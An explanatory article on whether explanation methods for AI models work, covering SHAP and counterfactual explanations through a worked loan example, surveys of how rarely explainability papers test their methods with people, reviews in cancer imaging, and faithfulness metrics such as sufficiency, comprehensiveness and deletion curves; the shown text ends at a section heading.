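# Do explanations of AI models work? How explanation methods are tested, why many are not, and what people read into them

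## What is an explanation method, and what would it mean for one to work?

An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account, meant for people, of why an AI model gave a certain output or how the model works. People want such accounts because most current models are opaque. A model learns from data how to turn inputs (an application form, a scan, a question) into outputs (a credit score, a diagnosis, an answer), and it stores what it has learned as numbers, often billions of them, that nobody can read as reasons. Engineers use explanation methods to look for faults in their models, and doctors may consult them before relying on a diagnosis. In the European Union, people significantly affected by a fully automated decision have a legal right to an explanation of it. The research field is called explainable AI, or XAI.

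The methods produce very different things, and a small case shows the difference best.

### One refused loan, two explanations

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a bank whose model has three inputs: age, yearly income and current account balance. Their applicant is 32, earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account, and the bank turns her down. They leave the workings of the model open. Suppose it is a plain formula, with money in thousands of dollars:

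score = income + 2 × balance + age

Suppose also that the bank lends to anyone who scores 110 or more. Her score is 50 + 8 + 32 = 90.

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. The best-known method of this kind is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For a formula that only adds up weighted inputs, and with inputs that vary independently of one another, SHAP comes down to one multiplication per input: the weight, times the distance between the applicant's value and the average value. Say the bank's average applicant earns $60,000, holds $7,000 and is 46. The average score is then 120, and the 30 points that separate her from it divide up like this:

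| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 60 | 1 | −10 |
| Balance | 4 | 7 | 2 | −6 |
| Age | 32 | 46 | 1 | −14 |

Her age did the most to pull her below the average, and her balance the least.

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who learns that the bank refused him on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted him on £45,000. For the applicant with a $4,000 balance, a balance of $14,000 would have been enough, since 50 + 28 + 32 is exactly 110. An income of $70,000 or an age of 52 would also have been enough. Wachter and colleagues point out that several counterfactuals usually exist and that the smallest is not always the most helpful,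 because some things about a person cannot change. A sensible bank would tell her about the balance, which contributes least in the table.

The two explanations are compatible. The attribution accounts for the gap between her score and the average score, while the counterfactual shows what would have got her the loan. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, also distinguishes between an applicant asking why the bank refused her and asking what to do differently next time.

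She also can't work out the second answer from the first, because the attribution doesn't include the pass mark. Her contributions would be −10, −6 and −14 whether the pass mark was 95 or 115, but at 95 she could pass by raising any one of the three inputs to the average, while at 115 she would have to raise all three.

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, built an example in which the two kinds of explanation disagree completely. Their system has three yes-or-no inputs, A, B and C, all of them "yes". The score is A + B + 10AC + 10BC, and the system decides in favour at a score of 1 or more. Because the inputs now interact, SHAP requires a longer calculation. It starts with every input switched off, switches them on one at a time, and records how much each adds to the score. It repeats this for all six possible orders and takes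 the average. C gets 10 points, and A and B get 6 each. Yet C never changes the decision, because it adds nothing when A and B are both off, and the score already reaches 1 without it when either is on. Running the same calculation on the decision instead of the score correctly gives C zero. But A and B then get one half each, and they would get the same if the system needed both of them instead of only one.

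Other kinds of explanation only make sense for larger models. A saliency map is a feature attribution drawn as a heatmap over an image or a text. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a few active features, which researchers then describe (as "mentions of debt", say). Language models can also write out reasons for their answers. A position paper by Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) lists all of these, along with mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. What researchers study now differs from what people use. Explanations built on internal concepts, including sparse autoencoders, were the topic of 31% of the explainability papers at three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and feature attribution was the topic of 18%. But about seven in ten of the 34 researchers and practitioners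 surveyed by Moshkovitz and colleagues had used feature attribution.

### Models that need no explaining

The loan formula above is readable by design. Anyone can see what it does with each input, so nobody needs SHAP to explain it. As Lundberg and Lee put it, "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". A post-hoc explanation is one computed after training, for a model that was not built to be readable.

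Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of relying on post-hoc explanations. She reasons that if an explanation matched an opaque model everywhere, it could replace the model. So an explanation of a model that we still need must be wrong somewhere, and the reader cannot tell where. An explanation can also match the model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether people will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the American data she has worked with, so a simpler model that uses race could copy the predictions quite well. It would yield the explanation that the original model predicts someone's arrest "because they are black", even though that model never used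 race.

The argument applies most strongly to explanations that stand in for a whole model. It applies less to a counterfactual, which makes one claim about one altered input that the bank can check by running the model again. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) accept that every explanation loses information, but they draw the milder conclusion that researchers should ask how closely a method matches the model, for which models and inputs, and whether that is close enough to be useful. They also don't accept without evidence that a model is "readable by design". Many researchers had treated attention weights, numbers inside a language model that govern how strongly it draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until tests cast doubt on that. Nobody knows how to build a readable large language model, which limits the advice to build readable models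 and matters more now than in 2018. Post-hoc methods are therefore often the only ones available, as Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, concede.

### Faithful, plausible, useful

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does; some authors call this fidelity or correctness. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, whether or not it is faithful. Usefulness is whether having the explanation makes people measurably better at a stated task. Jessica Hullman's *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* describes the obvious way to measure usefulness, a randomised experiment in which some people see the model's prediction and the input, others also see the explanation, and the researcher compares how well they do. The researcher has to choose the task first, because an explanation that helps a refused applicant decide whether to save up and reapply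 may not help an engineer find a fault.

Each of these qualities can turn up without the other two.

Suppose the bank writes to the applicant that her debts are too high. The explanation is plausible, since banks do worry about debts, but it doesn't describe how the formula works. The formula has no input for debt, and if she pays hers off from her current account, her score falls. Jacovi and Goldberg warn of this risk with text generators that learn from explanations written by people, because the training rewards convincing text without guaranteeing that it is true of the model. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the reader is a judge. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue.

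If an explanation only had to be faithful, the bank could hand over its complete model. Nothing could be more accurate, but a real credit model would convince or help hardly any customers. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this question in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that "the mere communication of an algorithm" is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual.

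Explanations that are useful without reflecting how a system reached its answers take some contriving, but Jacovi and Goldberg give an example. A system explains its answers with heatmaps over the text, which mark random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it, because the silly-looking heatmaps would make them less likely to accept the wrong answers. A user who had noticed the pattern could use it without believing any of the heatmaps.

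### Two links, three levels of testing

An explanation gives someone a true understanding of a model only if it matches the model and the person draws the right conclusion from it (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*).

In the Austrian case, the first link apparently failed. According to the judgment, which the legal database BAILII reproduces, the Vienna court saw clear signs that what Dun & Bradstreet had told the woman was contrary to the facts. The information showed that she had very good credit standing, but the assessment the operator relied on had found that she couldn't afford €10 a month. Even a careful reading of the information could not have told her why the operator refused her.

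The second link can fail even when the first is sound. Suppose the applicant who needs $14,000 moves to a job that pays $45,000 but lets her live cheaply, and after a year, at 33, she has the money. Her new score is 45 + 28 + 33 = 106, and the bank refuses her again. The counterfactual was accurate for a change in her balance with everything else fixed, but she assumed it would also hold at a lower income. Several later sections discuss what people add to explanations in this way. According to Baer and colleagues, a large literature deals with the first link, while the second is mostly untested.

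*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) addresses how to test either link and distinguishes three levels of evaluation, which researchers still use.

The least demanding kind of test involves no people. A researcher scores the explanation with a computational metric, for example by altering the inputs that an attribution ranks highest and checking whether the output changes as expected. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure being used. They also allow it when a method is not yet mature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

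At the middle level, ordinary people do simplified tasks. Volunteers might see a loan application with its explanation and predict the model's decision, which is called forward simulation. They might also say what the applicant should change to get a different decision, or pick the better of two explanations. These studies cost less than studies with trained experts and suit general questions, such as which explanations people can follow when they are short of time.

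The most demanding level tests explanations with real users doing real tasks, such as doctors diagnosing patients or a lawyer searching a bank's decisions for discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim ask that such studies include a comparison with explanations written by humans. This level directly tests whether an explanation serves its purpose, but it takes a lot of time and effort.

The three levels test different things. Computational metrics test only the first link. Asking people which explanation they prefer measures plausibility. Success at forward simulation requires both links to hold in most cases, so a good result is evidence for both, but a poor result does not show which one failed. Better performance on a real task does not prove that an explanation is faithful, as the punctuation heatmaps show. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the levels to inform one another, so that easily computed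 metrics would eventually stand in for something known to matter in practice.

### Why there is usually no answer key

We can check whether a model recognises huskies by comparing its answers with the labels people have given the photographs, but explanations have no such labels. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that humans cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg object to scoring explanations against the reasons people would have given. Such scoring rewards a method for matching human expectations, but the model may well have reached its answer in some other way, especially when the answer is wrong.

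With no answer key to check explanations against, researchers in the 2010s developed one saliency method after another and compared the heatmaps by eye, as Chaszczewicz (2023) recounts in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced one of these methods, states that there was no ground truth to measure against and that it follows earlier work in relying on qualitative evaluation.

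*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) separates two meanings of "ground truth", one about the data and one about the model. In the loan example, the first is what makes borrowers repay, and the second is which inputs change the model's score. Faithfulness concerns the second. Years in the same job may be an excellent sign that someone will repay, but an explanation of the loan formula that mentioned them would be false, because the formula doesn't use them.

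Researchers can partly avoid this problem by creating artificial data, so that they know which inputs contain the answer. But a model can score well on such data without using the inputs its designers intended, as Baer and colleagues note, and an explanation method that does well on artificial data may not do well on real data. Researchers can also test a method indirectly, by checking whether its explanations have the properties that faithful explanations should have. A later section describes these tests.

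Knowing a model completely does not always settle which explanation of a prediction is correct. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that one prediction can have many competing and contradictory explanations. This is true even of the loan formula, which we know in full. The table above compares the applicant with the average applicant, and age contributes most. If we instead compare her with the average successful applicant, who we can suppose earns $65,000, has a balance of $15,000 and is 50, income contributes −15, age −18 and balance −22, so her balance counts against her most. Both lists are arithmetically correct. To judge either one right or wrong, we would first have to decide whom the bank should compare her with.

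## How often are explanation methods tested, and why are so many not?

Estimates of how many explainability papers include a study with people range from 0.7% to 22%. Much of that gap exists because the researchers counted different papers and looked for tests in different ways.

### From 18,254 papers to 128

The lowest estimate comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025). The team spent three months with a research librarian building a search of Scopus, a large database of academic papers and preprints. The search found 18,254 papers from about a decade whose titles or abstracts contained "XAI", or a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning".

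They then kept only the papers whose title or abstract also had a word for people, such as "human" or "user", just before a word for testing, such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". This left 253, and three people scored each one. Sixteen were off topic, 109 contained no study with people, and 128 contained one. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers. Suh recalls in an article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that they had expected 30% or 40%.

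The true share must be higher, because the calculation treats the other 18,001 papers as untested even though nobody read them. Researchers often describe an experiment in the body of a paper without mentioning it in the abstract. The list of testing words also leaves out "study", so an abstract that mentions "a user study", the field's usual name for a test with people, passed the filter only if it also contained one of the other phrases.

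Other reviewers have found many more such papers. *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) analysed 607 explainability papers with user studies. If all 607 were among the 18,254, the share would be 3.3%, nearly five times the published figure. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) selected 97 core papers from only five years. Suh and colleagues accept that their search was imprecise, but point out that even a tenfold error would only bring the share to 7%.

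The search that found the 18,254 papers did not separate those that introduce an explanation method from those that only use one, and some of the papers did not need a test with people. Suh and colleagues give the example of scientists who use explanations to discover how a natural system works, since other experts can check the discovery directly. They believe such cases are a small minority.

They also found no study with people in 46% of the 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts contained a phrase like "human evaluation" or "user feedback". In some of the papers without a study, people had only supplied data for training the model. The 46% figure doesn't depend on what the search missed.

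### One conference paper in ten, or one in five

Counts of conference papers are less prone to this error because a person or a language model reads each paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR). The questions covered only what the authors claimed to have done, not how well they had done it. In 56% of the papers the authors claimed to have tested faithfulness, and in 11% they claimed to have run a user study.

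The team checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. That is little more than one check per question, so it barely shows how accurate the 11% figure is. The share of papers with user studies stayed between 9% and 12% at all six conference meetings, but a consistent misreading could also produce steady figures.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022), an older count done by human readers, examined 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve AI conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked convincing. Of the 312, 58% measured some quality of the explanations and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 16 papers, involved experts in the field where people would use the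 method.

Reviewers of earlier work found even less testing. One review, which Nauta and colleagues cite, covered 190 studies from 1990 to 2017, and only 21% had any evaluation beyond toy examples. Another, which Suh and colleagues cite, covered 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, a technique behind many game-playing programs, and 17 had no user testing. Between 2014 and 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence fell, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

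The 58% and the 56% measure different things. Plausibility was one of the two qualities that researchers measured most often in the older papers, so the share of those papers that tested faithfulness must have been below 58%.

The older count covered more kinds of conference, so the drop from 22% to 11% doesn't show that user studies have become rarer either. Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated their procedure on much smaller samples from the 2025 meetings of CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language processing), and found user studies in 19% and 20% of the papers. Neither team included conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

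| Count | Papers | How the team looked for tests | Share with a study with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a database | Keywords in title and abstract, then reading 253 papers | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine learning conferences | Language model | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Smaller samples from CVPR and ACL | Language model | 19–20% |
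| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method at twelve AI conferences | Human readers | 22% |

These figures suggest a share of roughly one paper in ten to one in five at the leading AI conferences. Across the whole literature, the share is probably lower than that but higher than 0.7%, though nobody has measured it well. Faithfulness tests are much more common, but over two fifths of the recent conference papers do not claim to include one.

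### How good are the tests?

We may still learn very little from a study with people. Pičulin and colleagues found that most of the studies in the 607 papers they examined had basic weaknesses. Other researchers could not reproduce them, the authors did not discuss their limitations, or they did not compare the explanation with either a baseline or a placebo. The participants and tasks also had little in common with real users and work.

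A placebo explanation looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. For example, a bank could tell an applicant that it refused her loan "because the model gave your application a low score". *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) argues that almost any explanation, unless it is obviously false, will make users more satisfied than none. If that is right, nearly any method will do well in a study that compares the satisfaction of users who got explanations with that of users who got none.

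Suh and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the 128 papers they reviewed. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Many researchers recruited students to test systems meant for doctors, pilots or security specialists. The tests often measured plausibility at best, because researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between the new explanation and one with grammatical errors or flawed logic.

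Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, attribute the confusion to researchers adopting user studies quickly, without clear guidelines, and copying questionable procedures from one another. As a result, the studies' results are hard to compare. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of user studies, also finds that many use weak methods, and it calls for standard reporting rules. A later section covers how to design a good user study.

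### Cancer imaging

Many studies that apply explanation methods to AI for cancer imaging don't report testing the explanations, even though the EU's AI Act treats AI in digital medical products for diagnosing cancer as high-risk. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024 that applied these methods to AI for radiology images such as CT scans, MRI scans and mammograms. Of these, 178 (48%) reported no validation of the explanations, although the review had already excluded papers that mentioned explainability only superficially.

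In 104 of the other 193 studies, the researchers relied on experts or users, typically doctors who judged whether an explanation seemed reasonable. Another 74 combined several approaches, usually including expert opinion. Only ten relied on numerical metrics, and most of those metrics measured the model's predictions instead of its explanations. A model can diagnose cancer accurately while its heatmaps highlight the wrong places, so accurate diagnoses don't show that the heatmaps are right.

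Whether a doctor approves of an explanation is also weak evidence of whether it is correct. Suppose a heatmap highlights a corner of the scan, far from the tumour, and the doctor rejects it as nonsense. The heatmap may be wrong, or the model may really be using that corner, perhaps because one hospital prints a label there. In the second case, the heatmap correctly shows a fault in the model that the doctor needs to know about. Nauta and colleagues stress that people cannot tell from looking at an explanation whether the fault is in the model or in the explanation method.

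*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter standard to a smaller set of 14 studies. The studies' researchers judged the explanations only by eye in five studies, took measurements on their own data in seven, and also tested the explanations on data from elsewhere in two. None of the 14 examined whether explanations changed how radiologists read the images or did their work.

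Fotopoulos and colleagues' larger review, by contrast, reports some validation in about 77% of mammography studies. The two reviews cover different papers and also differ in what they accept as a test. Fotopoulos and colleagues count a radiologist's opinion that a heatmap makes sense as validation, while Pesapane and colleagues put visual plausibility on the lowest of their four levels.

Explanation methods can do much worse when they are measured than when they are judged by opinion. In one of the 14 studies, researchers checked whether the strongest point of a heatmap fell inside a box that radiologists had drawn around the lesion. Three common heatmap methods scored between 0.30 and 0.41 out of 1, although the model classified the images acceptably. A low score doesn't prove that a heatmap is unfaithful, since the model may use tissue outside the lesion, but it should worry a doctor who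 uses the heatmap to locate the cancer.

### What researchers and practitioners do

Papers include only what their authors chose to publish, so Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used post-hoc or similar explanation methods in a recent project to learn about everyday practice. About 70% worked at universities and 18% in industry, so the results describe researchers better than companies. Respondents could give several answers to each question.

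Eighteen of the 34 had chosen their method because it was easy to implement or had good documentation, and 16 because it was popular. Only ten mentioned rigorous research and testing. The survey also asked how they had checked that the explanations were correct:

| Answer | Respondents (of 34) |
|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 15 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the subject | 13 |
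| Used a clear quantitative metric | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 4 |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct because they matched expectations | 5 |
| Did not check, and was not sure | 3 |

The most common check is to compare explanations with expert knowledge. Jacovi and Goldberg object to this because it mainly tests whether an explanation is plausible. The five who trusted explanations that matched their expectations made the same kind of comparison without consulting an expert.

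Fifteen respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of their explanations. The same number found it hard to understand the results or explain them to end users. Eight did not know which method to choose, and nine did not know how to set its parameters. Yet 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them significantly or moderately.

That satisfaction is hard to interpret. It would be wrong to dismiss 26 favourable reports, because an imperfect heatmap can still help someone find a real fault in a model. But Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people with good experiences may have been more willing to answer, and they cite earlier research in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Without a check, a user has trouble telling whether an explanation helps or only seems to.

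### Why so many go untested

The lack of an answer key makes faithfulness hard to test, as the previous section explained, but it does not seem to be the main reason so many explanation methods go untested. At the machine learning conferences, faithfulness tests are about five times as common as user studies, even though right answers are easier to get when testing usefulness. For instance, when people try to predict a model's decisions, researchers can check the predictions by running the model.

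Cost fits this pattern better, because researchers can test faithfulness with a computer but need participants for a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect, based on anecdotal evidence, that machine learning researchers avoid user studies because they are slow and expensive.

User studies are not always expensive. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) reports spending around £5,000 on two of them, including preliminary studies and software licences, and estimates that comparing one kind of explanation with a baseline would cost about £1,400. Experts' time is harder to get. In a project that researchers described on AIhub, a website about AI research, fraud analysts had to interrupt their daily work to take part. Expense and the difficulty of getting experts' time may explain why so few studies involve doctors or analysts, but they are weak reasons for skipping a small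 study with volunteers, and they don't explain why faithfulness tests are missing.

Some researchers also doubt that people make good judges. Nauta and colleagues collect several arguments for this, including that people prefer simple explanations close to what they already expect, which disadvantages methods that follow the model more closely. Suh and colleagues answer that researchers already test AI models on datasets that contain human biases. A better answer is that the objection applies much less to studies that measure what people can do with an explanation than to studies that ask which one they like.

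Some methods may also go untested because their purpose is unclear. Hullman complains that researchers design methods without thinking much about how people will use the results, then evaluate them against every general criterion they can think of. In the survey, 20 of the 34 respondents named greater trust as a goal, but a convincing false explanation could also increase trust.

Still, vagueness can't fully explain why so many methods go untested. About three quarters of the 617 conference papers claimed to demonstrate a concrete benefit, such as finding faults in a model. Many researchers evidently have a purpose in mind but don't check whether a person can achieve it with the explanation.

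Other authors think their explanations need no test. Suh and colleagues found this attitude repeatedly in the 109 papers without a study. Some authors wrote that their system was explainable by design. Others stated or implied that an explanation must be clear because it was short or in plain language, although short texts in the reader's own language can be baffling.

These authors are partly right. The loan formula in the previous section needs no faithfulness test, but it could still confuse applicants, and a readable model with hundreds of rules would confuse almost anyone. Designers also can't rely on their own sense of whether an explanation is clear. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts greatly overestimated how well they understood explanation methods they had helped create. About half of the 617 conference papers mainly concern models that the authors call interpretable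 by construction, so the belief that such models need no testing could account for many of the missing tests.

The last possible reason so many methods go untested is that researchers may gain more from inventing a method than from testing one. Of the 617 papers, 77% proposed a new method. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, Srinivas (2026) recalls that he and his colleagues organised a 2023 workshop on practical applications of explainability and were surprised by how few papers on applications they received. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat the design of an evaluation as a contribution, and Pičulin and colleagues want the AI community to value good user studies more. All this is consistent with researchers being rewarded more for new methods, but none of these researchers measured whether reviewers favour untested methods.

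Ignorance of the problem seems a less likely reason for the missing tests. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues read, eleven cited a 2017 paper criticising the lack of testing with people, and five of those eleven had no such test either. Skipping tests may not be unique to explainability research. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, when the team presented their results, researchers in medicine and in privacy and security said that validation was often missing in their fields too. A researcher in disability studies described developers who had tested their tool on a blindfolded sighted person instead of a blind person.

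Cost and the belief that readable explanations need no test are the reasons with the most direct support. Cost mainly explains why there are few user studies, while the belief can discourage both kinds of test.

### Can methods mature before their theory?

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods, and they discuss several objections to this. The most interesting one draws on the history of deep learning, the technique behind most current AI. Engineers found network designs that worked well before anybody could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. Explanation methods might develop in the same way. A related objection is that many existing methods are too flawed to be worth building a theory around, so researchers should try others instead. Another is that new methods can help practitioners quickly, while foundations may take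 years.

They reply that deep learning researchers could see models' predictions improving on shared benchmarks, whereas explainability researchers have no agreed way to tell whether explanations are improving, so more methods would probably add to the confusion. By foundations they mean not only theorems about existing methods but also clear goals and ways to test whether a method meets them, which researchers would need in order to know which methods to drop. Srinivas gives the example of ImageNet, an image-recognition challenge on which computer vision researchers agreed to measure their progress. He also regards some of explainability's problems as the growing pains of a young discipline.

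The reply is convincing about tests but less so about theory. Computer vision advanced with ImageNet as a test and without a finished theory of deep learning. Explanation methods could perhaps advance the same way if researchers agreed on suitable tests, even while they still disagreed about what an explanation is.

It can be reasonable to delay user studies. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept computational metrics for methods that are not yet mature, and Nauta and colleagues cite a warning from human-computer interaction research that testing a design on users too early can kill a creative idea or promote a poor one. A researcher with a new method could fairly cite either to defend a paper that has only computational tests, but neither would justify the third of the older conference papers whose only evidence was a few convincing examples.

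## How can one measure whether an explanation matches the model?

Most computational metrics of faithfulness use the method described in the first section, in which a researcher alters the input and checks whether the output changes as it should if the explanation is right. But the researcher must choose which parts to alter, how to alter them and what counts as success. An explanation that scores well under one set of choices can score badly under another.

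### Keep the marked words, or remove them

Imagine a model that rates comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives the comment "idiot shut up" 0.9, and it gives shorter versions these scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| idiot shut up | 0.9 |
| shut up | 0.8 |
| idiot | 0.6 |
| idiot up | 0.6 |
| shut | 0.3 |

Suppose one explanation marks "idiot" as the reason for the high score and another marks "shut". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of language models, defines two metrics we can use to compare them.

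Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when the model sees only the marked words:

sufficiency = score of the full text − score of the marked words alone

A low number is good, because it means the marked words alone produce nearly the original score. "Idiot" gets 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and "shut" gets 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so "idiot" does better on this measure.

Comprehensiveness measures how far the score falls when the marked words are missing:

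comprehensiveness = score of the full text − score of the text without the marked words

On this measure, a higher score is better. Removing "idiot" leaves "shut up", and the model's output drops by only 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. Removing "shut" leaves "idiot up", and the output drops by 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so "shut" now scores better than "idiot".

The arithmetic is correct. The comment contains two insults, "idiot" and "shut up". "Idiot" has good sufficiency because it is an insult by itself, but removing it leaves "shut up" intact. "Shut" has little effect by itself, but removing it breaks up "shut up", which is the stronger insult.

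Marking both "shut" and "up" would beat "idiot" on both metrics, with a sufficiency of 0.1 and a comprehensiveness of 0.3. But longer explanations have an unfair advantage, since marking the whole comment gives a perfect sufficiency of 0. DeYoung and colleagues therefore fix the length. They either use the average number of words that people marked in that dataset, or test several shares of the text, from 1% to 50%, and average the results.

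They also score randomly chosen words as a baseline. On one dataset of factual claims, attention weights had a comprehensiveness of 0.037 and random words 0.034. LIME, a method that alters the input many times and fits a simple model to the outputs, reached 0.212. Across all seven datasets, attention had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods tested, which suggests it was the least faithful. Yet on five of them it was the most plausible, meaning it agreed best with the words people had marked. LIME may have had an advantage because it finds important words by removing words, which is also how the metric tests them.

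### Removing a little at a time

Many attribution methods rank every part of the input, but a test that removes parts only once ignores most of that ranking. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced deletion and insertion curves for heatmaps over images. For deletion, the researcher removes pixels from most to least important and plots the model's score for a class such as "goldfish" after each step. For insertion, the researcher starts with an image that has little detail and restores the pixels in the same order.

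deletion = area under the score curve as parts disappear (lower is better)

insertion = area under the score curve as parts return (higher is better)

An older relative, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), averages the drops instead. After L removals it is

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × the sum of (original score − score after k removals), for k from 1 to L

All these curves assume that importance shows up early: a good ranking makes the score fall fast or recover fast.

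To draw the curves for the toxic comment, we need a few more scores. Suppose the model gives "idiot shut" 0.7, and gives 0 to "up" and to an empty text. If the ranking is "idiot", "shut", "up", the deletion scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0, 0, and the area is 0.42. If "shut" comes first, they are 0.9, 0.6, 0, 0, and the area is 0.35, which is better because lower is better for deletion. For insertion, where higher is better, the ranking that starts with "idiot" has the better area, 0.58 compared with 0.48. Deletion and insertion therefore favor different rankings, as the simpler metrics do.

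With images, the sharpness of a heatmap also affects its score. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that one method's deletion scores improved as its maps became sharper, but its insertion scores got worse. A researcher could therefore move the method up one ranking and down the other by changing a setting. The paper favours deletion because it starts from the real image and its early steps stay close to that image.

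### Predicting the size of the change

A feature attribution also gives amounts, and the metrics so far use only the order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric that checks the amounts. The researcher makes many random changes to the input, uses the attribution to predict how much each will lower the output, and compares the predictions with what happens:

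infidelity = average of (predicted drop − actual drop)²

In symbols this is E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²], where f is the model, x the input, I the random change and Φ the attribution. The predicted drop, I·Φ, is the sum of each part's attribution times the change to that part. So the metric assumes that the effects of different parts can be added together. It also assumes that the researcher has chosen the right kind of change.

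That choice can decide the winner. If removing a word counts as a change of 1, the predicted drop is simply the sum of the attributions of the missing words. For the toxic comment, these attributions have the lowest possible infidelity:

| Changes the researcher makes | idiot | shut | up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one word at a time | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Remove two words at a time | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
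| Remove all combinations, weighted as in SHAP | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

"Idiot" is the least important word in the first row and the most important in the second. Each row has an infidelity of exactly zero for its own kind of change.

Yeh and colleagues proved that different explanations are optimal for different distributions of changes to the input. SHAP's values are optimal for one distribution, the effects of removing each part alone for another, and the gradient (how steeply the output changes with each input) for tiny changes to one input at a time. The researchers present this as a strength, since one formula covers many existing methods and can generate new ones. It also means that choosing the changes comes close to choosing which method scores best.

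### Inputs the model has never met

Few people write "idiot up". When the model gives it 0.6, the score may be lower because "shut" is missing or because the phrase is unlike anything in the model's training data. Every metric described so far has this weakness, because removing parts of an input creates inputs the model was never trained to handle.

Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that if the first region restored to a plain grey canvas is oval, the model may classify it as a balloon. They therefore start insertion from a blurred copy of the image, which has no hard edges. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good model can infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

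In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) took a model that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. The model's accuracy fell to 0.5%. New models of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs therefore still contained most of the information needed to recognise the objects, and the first model failed mainly because it had never seen such images.

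A steep deletion curve is weak evidence that a heatmap matches the model, because removing almost any inputs can make accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried information. Accuracy still fell quickly when they removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones.

### Training a new model

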